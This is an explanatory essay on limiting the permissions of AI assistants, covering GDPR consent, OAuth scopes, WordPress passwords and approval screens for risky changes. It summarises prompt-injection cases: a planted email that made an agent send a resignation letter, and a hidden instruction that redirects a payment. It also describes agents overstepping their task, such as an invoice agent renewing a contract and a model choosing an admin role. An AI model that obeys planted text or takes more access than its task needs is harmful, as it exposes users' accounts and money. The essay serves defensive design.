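Suppose a marketing employee has administrator rights on her company's WordPress site so that she can install plugins. When she connects an assistant, WordPress accepts her approval because she is an administrator. But her role doesn't show whether the company lets her give outsiders access. A small firm may leave that decision to her, whereas a hospital should probably assign it to someone responsible for security and patient data.

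The company can prevent the confusion by deciding in advance who may connect assistants and which ones they may use. A WordPress site can also restrict application passwords to certain users with a few lines of code.

A vendor can't see its customer's internal rules. It can add a checkbox asking whether the person is allowed to decide for the organisation, but people will often tick it without thinking. Notifying the site's other administrators is more useful, because one of them may know that the person lacks that authority and can object.

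If a client forgets to delete a freelancer's administrator account when a job ends in March, the freelancer can still log in that September and approve an assistant. He has no right to do so, because his authority ended with the job.

A contract to maintain a client's website probably lets the contractor choose his own tools, such as a program on his computer that checks for broken links. He should ask the client before giving another company a standing administrator credential, because the client didn't hire that company. When he leaves, the client should delete his account, which normally also removes any application passwords he created under it.

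### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, as Mondaq's *The European Data Protection Board Adopts New Guidelines on Consent* summarises. The person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company must be able to prove that it got valid consent, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*. Article 7 also requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

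The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, interprets these rules in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Much of the discussion of the guidelines concerns cookie walls, which shut people out of a website unless they accept tracking. The board doesn't regard consent obtained this way as freely given. datenrecht.ch's *EDSA teilrevidierte Leitlinien zur Einwilligung* notes that this holds even if an equivalent service is available elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a plugin company that relied on consent couldn't justify making users consent before they can use its plugin by telling unhappy users to install a competitor's.

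A pre-ticked box or a slider already set to "on" doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, according to Global Compliance News' *EU EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020). A company therefore can't get consent through an update that switches on an agent and leaves users to find the setting.

Consent is also doubtful when one side has much more power than the other. If an employer asks its staff to connect their personal mailboxes to an assistant, for example, some may agree because they are afraid to refuse.

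A company doesn't always need consent to process personal data, because the GDPR provides five other legal bases: contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public interest and legitimate interests. It can rely on a contract when it needs a person's data to do what it has agreed to do for them, such as using a customer's email address to answer a support request. It may be able to rely on legitimate interests to keep security logs, if the interests of the people in the logs don't outweigh its own.

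### Permission to enter a system

A legal basis for processing a customer's data doesn't give a company permission to log in to her website. A vendor may lawfully use her email address to answer her question, but it still needs her agreement before it creates an access key for her site, even if the site contains no personal data.

A user who gives an assistant access to an account can't consent on behalf of other people whose data is in it. For example, when the owner of an online shop lets a support assistant into the shop's account, the assistant may be able to read customers' names, addresses and orders. The owner needs a legal basis for sharing that data. If the assistant's vendor processes it on the owner's behalf, the GDPR also requires a contract between the owner and the vendor.

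*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises this problem for bystanders, who never interact with an agent but are affected by it. The Meta employee's sister was one. Even if the employee had knowingly let Muse read her notifications, her sister had no say in whether Muse read the message.

A vendor should ask users for account access separately from asking them to accept its privacy policy. If one button covers both, users can't accept the policy without also granting access.

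### Do people understand these screens?

People can understand short permission requests. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes an online survey about apps that requested access to people's accounts through OAuth. The researchers recruited 100 people and excluded four who failed an attention check. Depending on the app, 91% to 97% understood that the usual request would give it full access to the data in question, such as their whole calendar.

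Many participants then acted on what they had understood. When the video-call service Zoom asked for access to the whole calendar, 42.5% said they were unlikely to agree. This fell to 12.0% when the researchers limited the request to the data Zoom needed. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and the participants weren't risking their real calendars. People also probably pay more attention to a screen in a survey than when they are in a hurry.

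Users understand long documents much less well. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) gave 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app, followed by a six-question quiz. Parents who saw plain text typically spent ten seconds on it, and 17.4% of them got at least five questions right. Adding illustrated slides raised the share to 41.7%, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some groups could review the material and try again, but even with the slides only 26 of 48 parents eventually passed.

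Understanding the policy made almost no difference to what parents decided. In the groups where parents could consent regardless of their quiz result, 97.3% of those who failed consented, compared with 96.9% of those who passed. The stakes were low, and some parents may have found the terms acceptable. But a company that treated their clicks as proof of informed consent would usually have been wrong.

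People also have trouble judging what an assistant needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports on 203 people who decided which data an imaginary assistant could share with other services. Only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types, and oversharing was more common than undersharing. Participants allowed unnecessary data to be shared 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. The researchers decided what counted as necessary, and some participants may have had good reasons to disagree. Still, a request that explains why the assistant needs each kind of data should help people refuse to share what it doesn't need.

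People with technical experience don't always read permission requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so actual habits are probably worse.

### Should vendors choose safe defaults instead?

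If many users agree without understanding what they are agreeing to, vendors could choose safe settings instead of showing a consent screen. Asking users to approve everything would probably fail the way cookie banners did, with people learning to click the requests away.

Giving users more settings may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that attempted seven actions beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions. One group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in a group that decided on each action as it came up. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of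 the decisions.

Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. The study is still a good reason to doubt that a page full of settings protects people, but it didn't test safe defaults chosen by a vendor, so it doesn't show that vendors would choose better.

The objection is right that defaults should provide most of the protection. An assistant should start with no access, get only the permissions its task needs, and lose them soon after the task ends. These limits protect even users who click "Allow" without reading.

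A vendor can't find one setting that suits everybody. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel service, yet allow too much for someone who never wants to share those details. Similarly, some website owners would welcome a support agent on their site, while others don't want any outside company there.

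Vendors also have their own interests, and Rank Math chose to create an administrator's password by default. A clear request would have let owners decide for themselves. Even if most owners hadn't read it, someone like Waaijer could have compared it with the code and warned the others about any difference.

### A request for a support assistant

A plugin company could put the necessary facts on one short screen. "Example Ltd" and "ModelCo" are invented names.

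> **Allow Example Ltd to read this site's SEO settings?**
>
> Example Ltd makes this plugin. Its support assistant needs the settings to answer your question. Example Ltd and ModelCo, which runs the AI model, will receive what the assistant reads.
>
> The assistant can read SEO settings and published pages. It can't read drafts or user accounts, and it can't change anything.
>
> Access ends when you close this chat, or after 24 hours at the latest. You can end it sooner by clicking "Disconnect" above the chat.
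>
> If you don't allow access, you can still read our help articles and email our support team.
>
> Please approve this only if you're allowed to give outside companies access to this site. We'll email the other administrators to let them know.
>
> [Don't allow] [Allow for up to 24 hours]

The heading includes the company's name and the kind of access because some people won't read any further. They wouldn't learn from a heading such as "Meet your new assistant" that they have a decision to make.

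The next lines explain why the assistant needs the settings, which helps the owner judge whether the request makes sense. They also name ModelCo, because an owner who trusts the plugin's developer may not want to send data to another company.

The description of what the assistant can read must match what its credential allows. An ordinary application password doesn't limit the assistant to reading, so a company that used one from an administrator's account would have to tell site owners, "This password can change anything on your site. We have set our assistant to read only." Fewer owners would agree to that, which gives the company a reason to build a credential with narrower permissions.

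The time limit protects people who forget to disconnect. The site itself should delete the credential when the time runs out, so that the limit doesn't depend on the company's servers. The "Disconnect" button should also make the site delete the credential, and it should stay visible throughout the chat so that an owner who becomes uneasy doesn't have to look for it.

The line about help articles and email tells owners that they can refuse and still get help. It has to be true, and the company shouldn't answer those emails more slowly to push people towards the assistant.

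The buttons should be the same size, with neither selected in advance. The site creates the credential only after someone clicks "Allow", and that button's label repeats the time limit for people who read only the buttons. The screen has no box for accepting terms or a privacy policy, because those are separate decisions.

The email to the other administrators is meant for cases like the freelancer's. He may believe he can still approve things for his old client, and the vendor can't check, but the client will know as soon as the email arrives.

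## How narrowly can an assistant's permission be drawn?

On Example Ltd's fictional consent screen, the owner reads that the support assistant will have read-only access for at most 24 hours. An ordinary application password can't enforce either limit, so the site needs a credential that has both limits built in.

A credential can limit which objects a program may touch, what it may do to them, for how long, which program may use the credential, and on whose behalf. An application password sets only the last of these limits, because it belongs to one user. A site could set all five by letting one named program change the titles of 40 listed pages for 15 minutes on behalf of one editor. Surapani and colleagues would also limit what a tool returns to the model, for instance by removing sensitive fields, and how much authority an assistant can pass to another agent when it delegates part of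 a job.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The user approves this access at an authorisation server, which issues a token to the program. *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, sets out how an assistant should use OAuth. Suppose a WordPress site has an MCP server that follows this specification, and the owner asks an assistant to check the site's pages.

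1. The assistant's application requests the pages without a token. The site refuses with error code 401 and names the scope it requires, say `pages:read`.
2. The application looks up the site's authorisation server and identifies itself. Its identifier can be a web address where its maker publishes details such as the addresses to which the server may send users back.
3. The application generates a random secret and opens the owner's browser at the authorisation server. It passes along the requested scope, the address of the site and a hash of the secret, but keeps the secret itself.
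4. The owner logs in and approves the request.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code.
6. The application sends the code and the secret to the authorisation server, which compares the secret with the hash and issues an access token.
7. The application repeats its request with the token. The site checks that the token is valid, is meant for this site and covers `pages:read`, then returns the pages.

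Suppose the model now tries to change a title. The site rejects the request with error code 403, the message "insufficient_scope", and the scope the change requires, `pages:write`. The application can request more access from the owner or give up. The title stays as it is until the owner agrees, regardless of what the model has read or misunderstood.

OAuth also avoids a weakness of WordPress's own approval screen, which returns the new password in a web address. With OAuth, that address contains only the one-time code, and someone who finds the code in the browser's history can't use it without the secret. MCP forbids putting access tokens in web addresses, as AI Engine's "No-Auth URL" option did.

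The MCP specification makes authorisation optional, and servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from local settings instead. If a site doesn't name the scope it requires, the application requests every scope the site lists. An application that needs more access is also supposed to request its old scopes again along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose them. By the end of a long conversation, its token may cover every job the assistant has done. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from withdrawing authority after use, and a site can do the first correctly but fail to do the second.

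OAuth can't stop a developer from requesting too much. According to research cited in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they don't need. In *MiniScope* (2025), Zhu, Tseng and colleagues examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT or Claude to services such as Gmail and Dropbox, and found that six requested more than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for access to 50 Gmail functions when 32 would have been enough. The interface advertised only reading, but the permission also let the connector change and delete mail. OpenAI and Anthropic may have narrowed these requests since.

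### What a scope can't express

A scope such as `pages:write` names an action and a type of object. It doesn't specify which pages the assistant can change, or whether it can change a page's title as well as its text. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes the problem as scopes that specify an operator, such as "edit", but not the operands that a user's task implies.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) illustrates why operands matter with a banking task from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for testing attacks on agents. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires setting scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. The notice also contains an attacker's hidden instruction to redirect payment 6, the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same function with different operands, so a defence that checks only the function's name must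 allow both or refuse both.

Many applications check only a tool's name before allowing a call. When a user clicks "Always allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder, the tool can still search the rest of the home directory, as *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools a model can call, but by default none of them authorises each call based on its actual values.

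Several additions to OAuth allow finer limits. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists three of them. The first, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), lets a program send a structured description of what it wants. (An RFC is a numbered document that defines an internet standard.) For the page titles, the description might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "wordpress_page_edit",
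  "locations": ["https://example.com"],
  "actions": ["change_title"],
  "pages": [101, 102, 103]
}
```

The standard only provides the fields for type, location and action, but WordPress would have to define the type and the list of pages, and write the code that enforces them.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another that either impersonates the user or names both the user and the program. If the token names both, a site's log could show that an assistant changed a title on behalf of an editor called Maria. If the assistant uses an application password instead, WordPress attributes the change to Maria alone.

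Resource indicators, the third addition, tie a token to one server. If an assistant's token for a WordPress site leaks, it won't open the owner's mailbox. It still works on the WordPress site, because MCP uses bearer tokens, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. Another extension, DPoP (RFC 9449), ties a token to one client. The client signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Someone who takes over the client's computer can probably use the key as well.

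MCP requires clients to use resource indicators. Its core list of authorisation standards doesn't include detailed requests, token exchange or DPoP, although developers can add features through optional extensions. The July revision didn't change the basic approach, and the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes it as refining ideas OAuth developers had used for years. A developer who follows the core specification therefore gets a token for one site with a list of scopes, and still has to add the restriction to 40 titles.

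### Where WordPress stands

When WordPress introduced application passwords in 2020, its developers wrote that they expected future versions to let users limit what each password could do. They were considering three kinds of limit. A password might work on only some sites in a network, allow changes to content but not to plugins, themes or users, or act in a lower role than its owner, so that an editor could create a password with only an author's rights. They planned to develop the feature as a plugin and propose it for WordPress itself once it was ready.

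Nearly six years later, WordPress doesn't appear to have added it. Plugin developers have built their own limits, which suggests that core still lacks adequate ones. Version 2.45 of PublishPress Capabilities, for example, lets a site owner choose separate rights for requests made with an application password. The owner could let an assistant edit posts and do nothing else, or create new posts without changing existing ones.

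These limits should also restrict someone who steals the password, since they apply whichever program sends it. The limits are still broad. Permission to edit posts covers the text as well as the title, and PublishPress's announcement doesn't mention an expiry date.

With the Axtolab AI Connector, the owner chooses which tools each connection may call, and the user's WordPress role determines which objects those tools can change. Both must allow an action. This works well for an assistant that goes through the connector, but the same application password normally also works on WordPress's general programming interface, so someone who stole it could probably do everything the role allows. An owner can reduce that risk by creating the password under a low-privilege account.

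In March 2026, *Changeset 14682* (obenland, 2026) added a way for users of WordPress.org, the WordPress project's own website, to create application passwords as they log in. The site accepts a request for a password only if the program's identifier is on an approved list. These identifiers aren't secret, so a dishonest program could copy one. It wouldn't necessarily receive the password, though, because the page shows the finished MCP settings to the user, who copies them into the chosen program. The list applies only to WordPress.org accounts, so it doesn't protect the millions of sites that run WordPress elsewhere, and it doesn't limit what an approved program can do.

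According to the changelog on *Rank Math SEO*, Rank Math moved to OAuth in version 1.0.278 on 8 September and added tools for fetching a site's redirections and its instructions to search engines. OAuth should at least spare users from handing an administrator's password to an assistant. The guide for AIOSEO, a competing plugin, still has them do that by copying a terminal command that already contains their site's address and application password. Many terminals save commands in a history file, which would leave a readable copy of the password on the computer.

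But the changelog doesn't list the tokens' scopes or lifetimes. An OAuth token could allow every administrative action for a year, so the switch to OAuth doesn't show that Rank Math has narrowed its permissions. The entry is also about assistants that users connect themselves, and doesn't mention the paused Support Agent.

### Forty page titles

Suppose a site owner wants an assistant to rewrite the titles of 40 pages. Three credentials would let it do the job:

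| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's application password | Everything on the site, including installing plugins and adding users | Until someone revokes it | Take over the site and create other ways in |
| Editor's application password | Editing, publishing and deleting any page or post | Until someone revokes it | Rewrite or delete the content, and possibly gain an administrator's rights |
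| Token for these 40 titles | Changing the titles of the listed pages | 15 minutes | Put the wrong text in 40 titles |

An editor's password can be used to gain administrator access, because WordPress lets editors on an ordinary single site put scripts in pages. If an administrator opens such a page while logged in, the script runs as part of the site, so it can obtain a nonce and create a new administrator. The site's owner can turn off this permission, but has to know about it first.

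Revoking either password may also fail to shut out a thief. WordPress lets a program that has already signed in request a new application password for the same account, so a thief who has one password for a minute could create another and keep access if the owner revokes only the stolen one.

WordPress core doesn't issue anything like the 15-minute token. The right to edit a page covers the whole page, so a developer would have to write a function that accepts only a page number and a new title, and make the token work with that function alone. The function should accept only plain text, because WordPress lets administrators and editors put code in titles. The authorisation server shouldn't issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens, because a thief who copied it would have access for far longer than 15 minutes.

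A thief could still do some damage, such as putting a fake support number in titles that appear in search results. But the owner can restore the old titles, and the thief loses access after 15 minutes.

### Is it enough that an agent inherits its user's rights?

Rank Math assured users that its agent had no more rights than they did. If the user is an administrator, that would be true of all three credentials in the titles example. An administrator therefore can't tell from the assurance whether the agent holds the password that gives control of the site or the token that changes 40 titles.

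The assurance does rule out the kind of confused deputy that reveals salaries to an employee who has no right to see them. But it sets only an upper limit. Let $P_{user}$ be the set of actions the user may take and $P_{task}$ the set that the user has granted for this task. The agent should have

$$P_{agent} = P_{user} \cap P_{task}.$$

The inherited-rights defence leaves out $P_{task}$. This omission matters little for a contributor who can write only drafts, but it matters a great deal for an administrator.

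An administrator has broad rights because the job includes many different tasks, but an assistant that only rewrites titles doesn't need all of them. The administrator could also delete the site by mistake, but would rarely do so because of a sentence hidden in a comment, as an assistant might, and doesn't leave a copy of their authority on a vendor's server. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent a managed identity and a narrow role of its own, and warns that without them it may be able to change data beyond what anyone intended. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells identity software, but the titles example supports it.

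Narrow permissions take time to set up. The owner of a small site may have only one account and may not want to define a new permission for each task. If the site keeps prompting for more access, this owner will eventually choose the widest option to stop the prompts. Narrow permissions are therefore practical only if software can set most of them automatically.

### Can software work out the right permission?

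Language models have mixed results when choosing scopes. Zhu and colleagues gave models a planned list of function calls and the scopes that would permit each one. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 found the smallest sufficient permission 70% to 83% of the time, while open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. A study cited in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) found that frontier models both leave out permissions a task needs and grant sensitive ones it never uses. Telling a model to be more cautious would prevent some of the unnecessary grants but make it leave out more of the permissions a task needs.

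MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates the answer instead. It starts from the agent's plan and the service's published list of scopes. Let $S_i$ be the scopes that permit call $i$ in the plan, and $c(s)$ the number of functions that scope $s$ makes available. The variable $x_s$ is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 otherwise. It then minimises

$$\sum_s c(s)\,x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S_i} x_s \geq 1 \ \text{ for every call } i.$$

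The chosen scopes include at least one that permits each call, and they open as few functions as possible. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, then blocks calls outside the approved set. The agent never receives the user's real credentials, because MiniScope adds them only after a call has passed the check. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* justifies this kind of design on the grounds that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

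Zhu and colleagues tested the system with invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. Using a model to choose the scopes cost an extra $0.063 per request on tasks that spanned several services. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were, which is often enough to undercut the time an assistant is meant to save.

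The researchers measured how small the permissions were, not how many attacks MiniScope stopped. MiniScope can't separate two calls that need the same scope, so it would allow both the rent change and the attacker's redirected payment if one scope covered them. There may also be more than one smallest permission. Suppose a site offers one scope for editing every page and another for editing everything a particular author wrote. If that author wrote all 40 pages, either scope is enough and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with its cost formula and doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Counting functions is a crude way to settle them, since one function that deletes a page can do more harm than ten that read.

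Progent, described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also checks the values in each call. Its rules can allow an agent to send Slack messages to Alice and nobody else. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that rules $P$ allow. A conventional program, which doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, checks whether the proposed rules $P'$ satisfy

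$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent automatically applies new rules that allow nothing beyond what the existing rules allow. Someone has to approve any other new rules, unless a setting is used to approve or deny them all.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion of permissions approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore come mostly from the language model's skill at writing rules, not from the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. The first set of rules, with no later changes, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

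The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 was harder to attack even without Progent, which reduced successful attacks against it from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent needs extra model calls to write and update the rules, but the paper gives no figure for the delay or expense. Users would have had to consider about 6% of the rule changes, because the rest only narrowed what the agent could do.

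*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete rules, and warns that hostile text could lead it to loosen them. The subset check catches any loosening, but that helps only if whoever approves the change notices the problem. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that persuades an agent to book the attacker's hotel when the user already wanted to book one. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their tests.

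*Beyond OAuth* describes PAuth, a system that derives signed permissions for particular operations from the user's request. In its developers' tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Results this good should be tested independently, particularly because Surapani and colleagues warn that a request can be ambiguous and that an attacker may be able to make the derived permission too broad.

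Attack tests have a blind spot as well. If an agent ignores a hidden instruction, the defence never has to decide whether to allow the harmful call, and the test counts this as a success. Sharma and colleagues therefore present the defence with calls the agent never made. They take AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, generate calls that each task doesn't need, and weight them by possible harm. A reversible read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that involves money or another person has a weight of 27. The score is

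$$\frac{\text{weight of the unneeded calls the defence allows}}{\text{weight of all the unneeded calls}}.$$

A defence can score 0 by refusing everything, so the researchers also count how many necessary calls get through. They tested five defences, including Progent and the auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Two had scores less than 0.009 apart, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Another scored low partly because it refused calls that were permitted for its tasks. Neither the attack success rate nor the number of completed tasks predicted how much unneeded access a defence left open. A vendor that reports only blocked attacks therefore hasn't shown that its assistant's permissions are narrow.

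### Tasks whose needs nobody knows at the start

The 40 titles are an easy case because the owner can list them. Shi and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email about this week's tasks says. At first the agent only needs to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, so the agent now needs to read more mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

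A legitimate request and a hostile one can both arrive by email and require the agent to have new permissions. Software can reliably detect that the agent's permissions are expanding, but it can't determine which additions the user would want. Refusing them all prevents the agent from finishing the job, while approving them all may give an attacker access to the inbox. Asking the user is safer, provided the user reads the request before answering.

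A website owner might ask an assistant to find out why traffic fell in March and fix the problem. The cause could be bad page titles, a broken redirect, a faulty plugin or a setting that stops search engines from indexing the site. A permission that covered every possible repair would be nearly as broad as an administrator's.

The owner could split this job in two. The assistant first investigates with a read-only token, then proposes a list of changes. If the owner accepts the list, the site issues a second token that allows only those changes. If the problem is the titles, the second token could include each page number with its exact new title, so that neither a model error nor theft of the token could cause a change the owner hadn't approved. Splitting works less well when each repair reveals the next problem, as when a plugin update breaks a page.

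During a task, an assistant can also acquire something that didn't exist when the user granted permission. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* raises the question of what should happen when a permitted call returns a new resource or a new identity. If an assistant creates a draft page, it seems reasonable to let it edit that draft until the token expires. If it creates a user account or another credential, the site shouldn't automatically let the assistant use it, because that access could last longer than the permission the user granted.

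These systems do little to restrict an assistant that works by clicking in the owner's browser. Progent's rules apply to calls to named functions and the values passed to them, and Shi and colleagues leave rules for clicks on a screen to future work. A narrower token wouldn't restrict such an assistant either, because the assistant uses the owner's session. The owner can limit it by giving it a separate browser profile that is logged in only to a low-privilege account. On a WordPress site, even an editor's account may be too powerful unless the owner has removed its right to add scripts.

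## Which changes should an assistant not make on its own?

An assistant that clicks in its owner's browser has all of the owner's rights, and even an access token with narrow permissions may allow a change that the owner would refuse. Software can stop such a change by checking each action when the assistant attempts it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The payment rules may allow the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before it needs another independent decision.

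An assistant can let the user decide by asking them to approve a particular action just before it happens. But people who see too many of these confirmations stop reading them, so an assistant should save them for changes where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Sorting changes by what they leave behind

When OpenAI wrote rules for Operator, an early browsing agent, it sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, according to the *Operator System Card*. The rules required Operator to ask before making a payment, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and barred it from trading shares.

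Ease of reversal is a poor guide when a change affects who can get into an account, because someone may use a new key before the owner deletes it. A second test is therefore whether the change creates access that outlasts the assistant's own. Together, the two tests suggest this order of treatment:

| Change | Can the owner undo it? | Does it affect access? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Yes, if the site keeps the old version | No | Do it and log it |
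| Changing many published pages, or moving them to the trash | Mostly, though visitors may have noticed | No | Show a preview |
| Sending a message, or paying a familiar shop | No, or only with the recipient's help | No | Ask for confirmation |
| Paying a new recipient, or deleting something permanently | Often not | No | Demand step-up authentication |
| Creating a standing key, or adding an administrator | Only if nobody has used it yet | Yes | Demand step-up authentication and notify the owner |
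| Changing a recovery address | Perhaps not, if the owner is locked out | Yes | As above, with a notice to the old address and a waiting period |
| Switching off two-factor authentication | Only if nobody has got in meanwhile | Yes | Leave it to the owner |

A preview is most useful when an assistant has misunderstood how much it should change. For example, an owner who wanted to change three drafts will notice if the preview lists thirty published pages.

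A service can also move a deletion up the table by making it reversible. If deleted pages stay in the trash for a month, the assistant can tidy a site with few interruptions, and only emptying the trash needs a stronger check. The same applies to payments if the service holds them for an hour before sending.

Step-up authentication requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action. The assistant must not be able to supply this proof. An emailed code fails if the assistant can read the mailbox, and a password fails if the browser fills it in automatically. A fingerprint on the owner's phone, or a touch on a physical security key, is better because software can't provide it by clicking. It also stops someone who has stolen a signed-in session but doesn't have the device.

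The approval a new key needs depends on what the key can do and how long it lasts. A key that can read published pages for an hour needs only a confirmation, while one with administrator rights and no expiry date needs the full procedure. Software therefore has to check the values in a request, as in the rent example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it.

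A notice about a changed recovery address must go to the old address or to another channel that the owner verified earlier, because the new address may belong to an attacker, as it did in the Instagram takeovers.

An assistant should not turn off two-factor authentication on its own, because other checks may depend on it and few tasks require turning it off. The owner can do so by hand, and the account stays protected until then.

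### Who writes the question?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker planted an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

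If the agent had needed approval and had written the question itself, it might have asked "Send your out-of-office reply?", and the user would have said yes. A misled model can describe its action wrongly without intending to deceive, because the description comes from the same misreading as the action.

Ordinary code can avoid this because it has the request that it is about to send. The process could work like this:

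1. The model proposes an action, for example changing Maria's recovery address.
2. The software stores the proposed request, looks up the current address and uses fixed rules to decide which treatment applies.
3. It builds a screen from the stored request, showing the account, the old address and the new one. A fixed sentence warns that anyone who reads the new mailbox may be able to reset the password.
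4. Maria approves or refuses on a screen that the assistant can't operate.
5. If she approves, the software runs the stored request.

The last step prevents the model from getting approval for one address and then submitting another. If $r$ is the request Maria approved and $H$ is a hash function, the server should run a request $r'$ only if

$$H(r') = H(r).$$

The approval should also work only once and expire after a few minutes.

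Even an accurate approval screen can mislead a reviewer if an attacker chose some of its contents. An attacker could give a new administrator account the display name "WordPress Security", so the screen should show the account's full email address and mark the name as unverified. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

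This is harder for an assistant that works by clicking. The browser's code can detect that the assistant is about to press "Save", but may not be able to determine what the website will do next. The website's server can identify the change because it receives the new recovery address. It should require step-up authentication for every change to a recovery address, since it can't reliably distinguish the assistant from the owner. People rarely change their recovery address, so the extra step is a small burden.

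### What browser assistants ask about today

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes three kinds of confirmation used by Google's Gemini assistant in Chrome. The assistant asks the user before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banks and sites with personal medical information, which ordinary code identifies from a list. It also asks before signing in through Google's password manager, and the model never has direct access to the stored passwords. Finally, it "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. This may not always succeed, because the software has to recognise a consequential action on a page it may never have encountered.

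A user who lets an assistant visit a site hasn't agreed to every change it could make there. The man who had requested his sleep data would probably agree when Chrome asked to open the health-tracking site. But he wouldn't know that the assistant was about to reset his password unless the third check caught it.

Chrome's design also limits which sites the assistant can reach. A separate gating function, which doesn't read untrusted pages, decides which sites are relevant to the task. Some are read-only, and the assistant can click and type on the others. Such a function should have stopped the assistant in the Comet demonstration from opening Gmail, because its task was to summarize a Reddit page. Parker writes that the simpler first version tracks only the sites where the assistant can act.

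Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the browser assistant from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files and messages. In every mode, the assistant needs explicit permission to modify permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. These rules should cover most ways of granting new access.

The guide doesn't explain how Anthropic enforces these rules. It says that in "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. This is hard to reconcile with a permission requirement that applies in every mode. Perhaps the model has to stop without an external check. The guide also prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages, but ordinary code can't determine which sentence led a model to click a button. A rule that depends on the model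 is still useful, but an attack that misleads the model may also cause it to break the rule.

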